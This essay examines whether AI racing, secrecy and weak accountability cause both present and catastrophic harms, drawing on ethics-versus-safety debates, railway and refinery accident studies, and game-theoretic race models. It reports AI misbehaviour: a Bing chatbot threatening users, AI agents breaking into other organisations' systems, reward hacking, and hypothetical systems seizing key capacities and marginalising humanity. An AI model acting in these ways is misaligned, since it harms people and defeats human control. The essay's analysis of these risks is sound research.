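# Do racing, secrecy and weak accountability cause both present and catastrophic AI harms?

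## The claim that present and catastrophic AI harms share causes

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually concern either present harm or catastrophic risk. Present harm is injury that AI systems already in use cause to identifiable people or groups, such as discrimination, a wrongful accusation of fraud or dangerous advice from a chatbot. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, comparable damage to society or a permanent loss of human control. Some researchers hold that both arise because companies race each other, keep secrets and face little accountability. Defenders of this shared-causes claim use it mainly to answer the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is doing today.

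In this claim, racing means competing to build or release AI first in a way that rewards spending less time or money on safety. Opacity includes both institutional secrecy, where a developer chooses not to disclose data, tests, incidents or decisions, and model opacity, where nobody, including the developer, can explain why a model behaves as it does. A developer could end its secrecy by publishing this information, but that would not make the model's behavior explainable. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Calling racing, opacity or weak accountability a driver of harm means that it makes the harm more likely or worse, but is not enough to produce it.

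*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME magazine article by the academics Brauner and Chan, gave the shared-causes claim much of its present form. Its example of a present harm is an algorithm that a health system used to allocate care by need. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for need, and institutional racism meant that less money had been spent on them. In its hypothetical catastrophic example, companies and armies keep handing work to AI because it is cheaper than people, until AI systems run most of what a society depends on. If those systems then pursue goals nobody intended, people could lose control permanently or die out.

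### Two research communities

AI ethics researchers focus on present harms, while AI safety researchers focus on loss of control and other severe risks, though the two communities overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on machines more capable than people, and to a later technical agenda on problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers work on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems that people already use.

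The communities also tend to explain failure differently. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and old inequalities that a system encodes. So anyone who claims that the harms share causes is joining an existing disagreement about what those causes are.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers don't collaborate much. In a set of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to sort 3,555 papers by how they treat the tension between the fields, and classed 95.4% as disengaged from it. Only 59 papers counted as "critical bridging", which means treating a problem as one for ethics and safety together. The count is rough because the researchers'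 own ratings of a sample agreed only moderately with the model's until they reviewed the differences.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about poor transparency and inadequate governance, which gives the shared-causes claim some support. But ethics researchers mostly want governance to assign liability and hold someone accountable, while safety researchers mostly want it to make systems technically reliable. The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, the question of whose values a system should embody and how to train it to follow them, which is not closely related to racing, secrecy or accountability.

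### The distraction charge

The quarrel became widely visible with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It described labs "locked in an out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

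Nine days later, the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers replied in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). The pause letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves," they wrote, with a fantasy of AI utopia or apocalypse when companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They said the letter addressed none of these harms.

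That last point was a little unfair, because the signatories had mentioned propaganda and job losses and had asked for liability for harm caused by AI. But they had not mentioned the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose work is used to train it.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain the charge more fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what to worry about, so public attention concentrates on a few issues. Making extinction a global priority therefore takes attention and effort away from work on privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They also claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known risks, while putting known risks first does not impair work on extinction. These observations about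 institutions are plausible, but the four researchers support them by argument and analogy and do not measure how much attention has moved.

### Answers that appeal to common causes

In August 2023, Brauner and Chan replied to the most common objection they had met, that concern about extinction from AI distracts from its present harms. They argued that the two problems "share a common core". They had a stake in the matter, because both had helped to write and collect signatures for a one-sentence statement, published that May, whose signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

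They describe two root causes. The first is the technical problem that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and their example is the hospital algorithm. The second is competitive pressure together with limited accountability. They cite Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The Dutch case is an odd example of the second cause, because a tax office has no competitors.

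In the argument for catastrophic harm, organisations that compete and answer to few people replace expensive workers with AI. Under the same pressure, developers release systems quickly with less testing, build general systems where narrow ones might be easier to control, and let systems act with more autonomy. AI then comes to control key productive, managerial and military capacities. If nobody can make it behave as intended by then, systems whose goals conflict with humanity's could marginalise people or wipe them out. Of the two root causes, competition puts the systems in charge and the technical failure makes that dangerous, so racing alone would not lead to extinction.

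Brauner and Chan grant that work on ongoing harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk. They claim only that common causes leave much room to cooperate, for instance on four measures that range from democratic oversight of computing power to independent audits. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) also lists competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want among the concerns that ethics and alignment researchers share. But it cites Brauner and Chan's article for this, so it adds no independent support.

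In *We are fighting a shared battle*, published six days before the pause letter, Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin (2023), located the root of AI harm in the power of companies to make decisions that affect much of humanity "without any oversight". He describes two possible worlds. In one, AI remains fairly stupid, and the pursuit of human-level AI provides cover for the damage that bad systems do while a few firms grow stronger. In the other, superintelligence is close, and those firms are risking everyone's lives. The firms are the same in both worlds, so people who disagree about the technology can oppose them together. Futerman adds that a stupid system could also cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear command, so a person can doubt superintelligence and still worry about mass death.

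Futerman's argument is more political than causal. He identifies whom a coalition would have to restrain, but he does not show that a biased hospital algorithm and a runaway system come about in the same way. He also attributes reckless use of AI by governments and armies mostly to hype from the same few companies, which would need to be shown case by case.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of the claim that centres on secrecy. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, published it in June 2024. The risks they name range from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to loss of control and possibly human extinction. They argue that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight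 and hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work. The companies have only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold a company to account, but confidentiality agreements silence them, and ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it covers illegal conduct and many of these risks are not yet regulated. The employees asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements over risk, set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism and refrain from retaliation.

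This testimony about secrecy deserves weight because the signatories had seen it from the inside. However, eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, so the testimony is mostly about one company. Hilton and colleagues also assert the range of risks without explaining how, for example, withholding test results would entrench inequality.

The alliance has since grown well beyond researchers. The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a path on which companies race to replace people and power gathers in "unaccountable institutions and their machines", with risks that run from privacy to national security. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration's backers include the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. This is good evidence that people with very different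 fears can sign the same document, but it doesn't establish whether those fears have the same cause.

The familiar list of racing, secrecy and weak accountability combines causes from these versions, which agree on weak accountability but on little else. Brauner and Chan blame competition and don't list secrecy as a cause. The employees put secrecy first, and they describe a financial incentive to escape oversight that even a monopolist would have. Futerman identifies power as the root cause.

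### What the critics already accept

Much of the shared-causes claim appears in a statement by critics who reject its catastrophic premise. In DAIR's reply to the pause letter, the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers call for regulation that enforces transparency by requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also want builders to be accountable for what their products put out, and they attribute the "current race" towards ever larger AI experiments to "the profit motive". But they consider the powerful digital minds imaginary and the ideology behind the fear of them dangerous.

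It is easier to see where the sides part if one lays the argument out:

1. Racing, opacity and weak accountability contribute substantially to present harms.
2. They contribute substantially to catastrophic risk.
3. They do so by the same mechanisms.
4. Acting on them reduces both.

Therefore concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe need not compete.

Premise (4) does not follow from the other three. Suppose that racing leads companies to skip tests, and that skipped tests lead both to abusive chatbots and to systems that escape control. A law that required only tests for escape would leave the chatbots as abusive as before. A measure can also help prevent one kind of harm while making the other harder to address. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on the open release of models and training data make sense if the aim is to prevent an AI beyond human control, but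 could hinder transparency and action against monopolies. Evidence of shared causes is therefore not enough to support (4), which also needs evidence about particular measures.

The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from (4), because (4) covers only work on the shared drivers, and much work addresses other problems. A grant to study deception in future systems and a grant to audit a welfare algorithm still compete if they come out of the same budget, and the distraction charge was originally about that competition.

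A reader can consistently accept (1) and reject (2). Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" and founded DAIR, comes close to that position. Interviewed in October 2026 for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she called claims of existential risk overblown and accused AI executives of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Several companies had admitted that summer that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* cited these incidents against people who dismiss catastrophic risk. The break-ins make it harder to call loss of control imaginary, but they do not establish (2), which also requires that such failures could grow into a catastrophe and that racing, opacity or weak accountability contributed substantially to them.

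Someone might accept all four premises and still conclude that there is no need to talk about extinction. Richards and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that work on probable harms may well prevent extinction, which they consider improbable. Critics have another reason to avoid talk of existential risk. As Bristow and colleagues explain, it makes a company's technology sound powerful, which attracts investment and recruits and gives its executives more say over regulation. If so, such talk worsens the lack of accountability that, according to (1), causes present harms. The "Right to Warn" employees complicate that view, because they raised the prospect of extinction to demand more scrutiny of companies.

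## What it takes for two harms to share a cause

The claim that racing is behind both wrongful fraud accusations and catastrophic risk could mean that racing starts the events that lead to each, that it makes each somewhat worse, or only that the word "racing" fits both stories. Not all of these would be a reason to do something about racing.

Someone tracing the bias in the hospital algorithm from Brauner and Chan's article would come first to the use of past spending as a stand-in for need, and then to institutional racism. A root cause is the factor where such a search ends, the one people must address to keep the harm from recurring. But where the search ends depends partly on what the investigator can change. An old definition from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which Wright (2002) quotes in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, made this explicit. If preventing any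 one of several conditions could have averted an accident, investigators were to blame "the one most easily preventable".

A contributing cause makes a harm more likely in its own right. A deadline would have been a contributing cause if it had pushed the designers to use the spending data they already had. An amplifier contributes only by enlarging the effect of another cause. Selling the algorithm to a hundred more hospitals would amplify the harm, but only because the algorithm is already biased. Contributing causes and amplifiers are both drivers, and the shared-causes claim requires only shared drivers, so Brauner and Chan did not have to find root causes to answer the distraction charge.

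Two harms can have different causes even if those causes go by the same name. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Risk Repository* that people often use one name for different risks. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Names for causes can mislead in the same way. "Lack of transparency", for instance, might mean institutional secrecy or model opacity, and a court order to publish would address only the secrecy.

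### Common causes and causal chains

Two harms have a common cause when one factor leads to both and neither harm leads to the other. A storm can bring down a power line and flood a road, and pumping the road dry will not restore the power. In a causal chain, one harm leads to the other. If the flooded road keeps an ambulance from reaching a patient, pumping it dry in time saves a life, even though nobody can stop the storm.

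Racing is the common cause in the earlier example, because it leads companies to skip tests that could prevent both abusive chatbots and systems that escape control. Making the chatbots polite afterwards would not reduce the chance of an escape. Requiring companies to run all the tests might reduce it, because the skipped tests contribute to both harms.

In a causal chain, by contrast, one harm leads to the other. Suppose AI-generated fakes make people distrust public warnings, and a government then cannot persuade them to act in an epidemic. Reducing the number of fakes would reduce catastrophic risk, even if companies kept racing. Some researchers think present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. That would give people who fear catastrophe a reason to prevent present harms, but that reason would not depend on a shared cause.

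One driver can also cause harm through another. Slattery and colleagues include the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for harm in their description of poor transparency. If nobody can explain why a model rejected a loan application, a court may struggle to decide who was at fault. Model opacity then causes part of its harm by weakening accountability, and anyone who attributes that harm to each driver separately counts it twice.

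### Where racing appears in lists of AI risks

The categories used in surveys of AI risk make it hard to see whether racing causes both present and catastrophic harms. Slattery and colleagues' repository sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are presented as a classification by effects, but the subdomains include possible causes as well. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are listed alongside environmental harm, and "lack of transparency or interpretability" alongside discrimination and the development of weapons. The definition of competitive dynamics also includes its supposed effect, since it covers rivalry that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". If a company rushed out a discriminatory system to beat a rival, the repository would list the rush and the discrimination separately, without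 linking them.

Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause, but they record only whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. Those shares reflect what 74 documents discuss, so they don't measure what causes harm in the world. They acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, which someone would need to know to test the shared-causes claim.

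*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) places racing earlier in the chain of causes. It lists the "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe and calls it an environmental or structural cause. The other three are malicious use, accidents that arise inside complex organisations, and "rogue AIs" that people cannot control. These categories overlap. Companies that put profits ahead of safety belong under the race, while companies that fail to invest in safety research belong under organisational risks. A laboratory that cut its safety team to overtake a rival and then had an accident would fit both. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss connections between the sources, and the overlap does little harm to their aim of finding places to intervene. But it matters when estimating how much of the danger comes from racing.

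Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing worsens three kinds of AI risk "through different pathways". The three are misuse by people, misalignment (systems that pursue goals nobody intended) and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of economies and institutions. The harms they cover range from injuries to individuals, through catastrophes (harm that reaches roughly 10% of the world's population), to extinction. Racing gives criminals powerful tools that companies have not yet secured, leaves less time to test for misalignment, and spreads AI through critical infrastructure before society can adapt. If they are right, racing is a shared cause but does not produce all its harms by the same steps, which casts doubt on premise (3).

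*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) separates causes from effects most clearly. Its causal diagram ends in human extinction. The step before extinction consists of five ways in which people might release an AI system whose effects they could neither stop nor survive. For example, the developers might fail to notice how powerful the system was, or somebody might steal it. The step before that consists of social conditions that make such a release more likely, including "unsafe development races". A race makes developers more likely to misjudge a system, and it makes theft easier because good security is hard to set up in a hurry. In this account, racing causes deaths only indirectly. Critch and Krueger deliberately leave out present harms, so their diagram doesn't show whether the same races also produce discrimination or bad advice.

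### Three tests for a shared cause

The removal test estimates how much a harm would shrink if one driver were absent and all else stayed the same. Premises (1) and (2) depend on this test because each is a claim that a driver contributes substantially to harm. The mechanism test checks whether a driver produces both kinds of harm by the same steps, which is relevant to (3). The remedy test checks whether one measure against a driver reduces both kinds of harm, or reduces one and leaves the other unchanged or worse. This is relevant to (4).

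The removal test shows how much the chance of each harm would fall without a shared driver. In an example with invented numbers, a driver raises the chance of a serious present harm over a decade from 30% to 50%, and the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. Removing the driver would lower the chance of the present harm by 20 percentage points out of 50, or 40%, and the chance of catastrophe by 2 points out of 3, or two thirds. If the chance of catastrophe without the driver were instead 2.8%, removing the driver would still cut the chance of the present harm by 40%, but it would cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.2 points out of 3, or about 7%.

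| Invented case | Chance with the driver | Chance without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Catastrophe, strong driver | 3% | 1% | about 67% |
| Catastrophe, weak driver | 3% | 2.8% | about 7% |

The two harms share a cause whichever figure is right. But if the driver is weak, a person who mainly fears catastrophe should spend most of her effort on whatever accounts for the remaining 2.8%. Work on the driver could still be worthwhile, since even 0.2 points off the chance of mass death could matter a great deal, but she could not call the driver's contribution substantial. A critic who thinks AI cannot cause a catastrophe can use the same arithmetic, because a driver that triples a chance of zero leaves it at zero.

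The risk reductions from removing different drivers do not have to add up to 100%. For example, if two percentage points of the 3% chance of catastrophe depend on racing and weak accountability both being present, removing either one would lower the chance to 1%, a cut of two thirds. A campaigner against racing and a campaigner against weak accountability could then both truthfully say that success would remove two thirds of the risk.

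Real drivers do seem to depend on each other in this way. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely and want to sell quickly, yet rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators demand extensive tests and unsafe drugs lead to lawsuits and ruin reputations. The harm from racing therefore depends on how accountable the competitors are. The removal test holds accountability at its present level, so its result could change if that level changed.

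The invented figures also show how a present harm can signal a higher risk of catastrophe without causing it. Suppose that half of 20,000 similar societies have the strong driver, and that the two harms occur independently within each half. Among the 10,000 with the driver, 5,000 suffer the present harm, and 3% of those, or 150, also suffer a catastrophe. Among the 10,000 without it, 3,000 suffer the present harm, and 1% of those, or 30, also suffer a catastrophe. In total, 180 of the 8,000 societies with the present harm suffer a catastrophe, or 2.25%, compared with 220 of the 12,000 without it, or about 1.8%. So a society that sees the present harm has some reason to worry more about catastrophe. But if the present harm were repaired everywhere and the driver left unchanged, there would still be 400 catastrophes.

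The result of the mechanism test depends on how much detail is used to describe the harms. "Somebody made a mistake" describes any two accidents, while a full description fits only one. The useful level of detail is the one at which somebody could intervene. In Grey and Segerie's account, every pathway from racing begins with haste, then leads to poor security, missing tests or premature adoption. A measure that gave every developer more time could help with all three, whereas one that improved security would help mainly against misuse. So even if a driver fails the mechanism test in its later steps, a single remedy may still work if it acts early enough.

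The removal test also involves imagining that one driver disappears and nothing else changes, which no government can bring about. An actual law against racing might slow every company down but also protect the largest from new competitors. A driver can therefore pass the removal test for both harms even though every available measure against it fails the remedy test.

### The same question in industrial safety

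Safety researchers have argued for almost a century about whether minor and major accidents have the same causes, and unlike AI researchers, they have records of both. Wright traces the idea that the causes are the same to H. W. Heinrich, whose 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* drew on his 17 years of experience, mostly in the insurance industry. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 would injure nobody, 29 would cause minor injuries and one would cause a disabling injury. Many people concluded from this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, that a company could prevent the disabling injury by reducing the number of harmless accidents.

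The triangle only describes how often accidents of each severity happen. The common cause hypothesis is a separate claim, that near misses, minor accidents and major accidents have similar causes. Wright thinks both supporters and opponents have confused the two, and her example of railway maintenance workers illustrates the difference well. A train tends to either narrowly miss them or kill them, so their accidents form nothing like a triangle, whatever the causes. Other researchers have found quite different ratios in other industries. A company that used a fixed ratio to predict its deaths would be relying on an average over very different kinds of work.

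Heinrich classified 50,000 accidents by cause and found that faulty instruction, inattention and the other causes on his list accounted for similar shares of major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. But he allowed only one cause per accident, seems to have assigned the causes himself, and reported no check on whether others would have classified the accidents the same way.

The 1980 edition of his book, with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejected the hypothesis. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost none of the less serious injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. The edition also reported that over 40 years the frequency of injuries had fallen by 80%, while deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by 67%, and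 presented this as a sign that preventing frequent accidents had only partly prevented severe ones.

Wright replies that two rates falling together look more like support for a connection than evidence against it. She is right that the falling rates don't refute the hypothesis, but they don't establish it either, since many things change in industry over 40 years. The electricity figures are harder to dismiss. Live wires are a different hazard from heavy boxes, and teaching workers only to lift boxes safely would not prevent many electrocutions. Still, the same careless management could have neglected both the wiring and the lifting training.

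To test the hypothesis properly, Wright collected 240 incidents from one UK train company for her doctoral thesis. She sorted them into those that caused death or injury, those that caused damage, and near misses. She then assigned causes to each incident from a list of 21 types, which ranged from lapses of attention and broken equipment to poor training, bad procedures and workplace culture. This gave 750 causes in total. She compared the groups by the share of causes that each type made up, rather than by the number of causes per incident, because the investigations differed in depth.

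Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly in share between the groups, and all three were more common in the serious incidents. Errors that come from not knowing what to do made up 10.2% of the causes in the incidents with death or injury and 2.3% in the near misses. The figures for training were 7.7% and 0.7%, and for procedures 16.6% and 6.9%. Wright called this "qualified support" for the hypothesis. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005), in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, also compared accidents and near misses at one UK railway company. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, tested Dutch cases of trains passing signals at danger and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

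The support is weaker than "three out of 21" suggests. A study can miss a real difference, especially when it has far fewer serious incidents than near misses. Wright also set a strict threshold for significance because she was making many comparisons at once, which is good practice but makes small differences harder to detect. When she grouped the 21 causes into four broad classes, two classes would have differed at the usual 5% threshold: technical faults, and a group containing training, maintenance and communication with managers.

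Management is also responsible for training and procedures, so two of the three causes that did differ are closely related to weak accountability. Failures of management may matter more in serious accidents, but Wright suspected that part of the difference came from the investigators. Managers expect to find faults in training and procedures. Drivers who reported near misses in confidence, and whom Wright interviewed herself, may not have recognised the gaps in their own knowledge.

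### What happened at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured at least 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to form an independent panel, and BP set up and paid for one led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which is mostly about slips, trips and falls, from process safety, which is about controlling dangerous materials and equipment so that nothing leaks, burns or explodes.

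The panel's central criticism, quoted by Uchenna Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, was that BP had achieved a "significant improvement" in personal safety but had not emphasised process safety. The panel found that BP mistook better injury rates for a sign that process safety at its US refineries was acceptable. According to the US Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007), the company tracked some figures relevant to process safety but failed to understand or accept them.

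BP's programme failed the remedy test because fewer workers were getting hurt but the refinery was still in danger of exploding. Falls and explosions may still have had some causes in common. The Chemical Safety Board blamed the disaster on failings at every level of the company, and those failings may also have caused some of the falls. But handrails and warning signs address only the later steps that lead to a fall, not any cause it shares with an explosion, so injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

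Other evidence from industry is less stark. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, describe industries in which minor injuries have levelled off but large fatal accidents still come as a surprise. However, Wright cites figures from oil exploration and production in which deaths had a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be perfect) with injuries that led to time off work, and 0.47 with injuries that led only to lighter duties. The figures are rough because the companies recorded injuries by different rules, but minor injuries evidently carried some information about deaths.

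### What carries over to AI

The railway evidence compares events of the same kind with different outcomes. When a driver passes a red signal, it is largely luck whether another train is in the way. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 might be near misses in this sense, if a more capable agent could do the same thing and cause far more damage. In that case, the railway evidence is at least a precedent for expecting the small event and the large one to have similar causes.

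When a tax office wrongly accuses families of fraud, the error is not a near miss for a permanent loss of human control. The two are related roughly as a fall on a staircase is to a refinery explosion. Careless management could cause both, but the hazards and safeguards differ. Most of the present harms that AI ethics researchers study are of this kind, and for these harms, Wright's results give very little support to the shared-causes claim.

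An AI company could repeat BP's mistake if it recorded fewer abusive replies from its chatbot every year and concluded that it also had its most capable systems under control. Abusive replies are easy to count and matter to users, but their number is about as poor a guide to control as BP's injury rate was to the chance of an explosion.

Nobody can repeat Wright's comparison for AI catastrophes, because none have happened. Researchers could compare present harms with near misses such as the break-ins, but they would need the same people to investigate both, in the same depth and with the same list of causes. AI companies investigate many of their own incidents, while courts, journalists and public inquiries investigate welfare scandals. If the companies tended to blame the model and the inquiries tended to blame the management, the two kinds of harm would appear to have different causes even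 if their causes were the same.

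## How racing lowers safety in models and experiments

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the claim that racing would contribute to one rests largely on game theory. Researchers assume what the competitors want and know, then work out how much safety each would give up. Experiments and races in other fields partly test those assumptions.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, since extended by several researchers, in which teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. In this model, precautions slow a team down but cost no money.

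The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much that team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

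Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead in capability over the second team L, and the enmity e. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must make up the lead by choosing a safety level just below s − L, and as the winner it would then expect almost s − L. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − L > (1 − e)s, which means s > L/e.

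The leader can therefore raise its safety to L/e before the second team has a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, L/e).

Armstrong and colleagues report the same result for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The second team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. It would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, even though the technology and the teams' skill are unchanged. Adding teams also raises the risk, because the second-best of many is usually closer to the best. With enmity 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster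 is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

In this model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety because it has no use for extra speed, so ending the race would remove all of the danger. This result depends on the assumptions that precautions only slow a team down and that every team knows how to achieve complete safety. A real developer without rivals would still have to pay for precautions, and might not know which ones work.

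### What the racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may be safer if they know less. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Capabilities and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
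|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind, which is why public knowledge is the most dangerous in the first row. In the second row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know is too sweeping.

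Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, worked out more fully when information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the best score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows, the state with the better score becomes almost certain to win, as in the original model. If m is 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

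When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from cutting corners, so they soon stop.

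Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built intercontinental missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An honest and credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These examples don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to fit it.

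They also admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. The result is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about whether AI companies should reveal their progress to one another. It has even less bearing on whether companies should tell a regulator about failed safety tests.

The effect of a large lead is also less certain than the formula suggests. In the original model, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers laggards that may deploy a risky technology themselves. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it found that a larger gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

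### When unsafe play wins

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which companies choose to play SAFE or UNSAFE in each of many rounds. Playing SAFE costs money and moves a company forward one step. Playing UNSAFE avoids that cost and moves it further, for example 1.5 steps. Companies earn a little in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A company that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Han and colleagues calculate which strategies spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better.

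In a short race the prize matters far more than the earnings from each round. Two companies share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair gets there 1.5 times as fast. Over time, each unsafe company therefore earns 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much as it would if both were safe. The pair is better off safe if this factor is less than 1, which requires p to be above about 33%. But an unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and this extra incentive means that safe play spreads only if p is above about 78%. If unsafe companies are s times as fast, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

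When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, all the companies would do better if they were safe, yet unsafe play takes over. Above 78%, the fear of a setback is enough to keep them safe. Below 33%, unsafe play is better for the companies as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could reduce welfare. However, their model measures welfare as the average payoff to the players. They found similar results when racers share the damage from a setback, but that still leaves out anyone who isn't in the race, so a government that relied on the 33% threshold would overlook harm to the public.

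Long races can favor safety because steady income matters more in them than a distant prize. With a setback risk of 60%, unsafe play dominates short races, but safe companies do better in long ones. So do companies that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Safe play does better still if others are likely to discover unsafe work, because a company that is caught loses that round's earnings.

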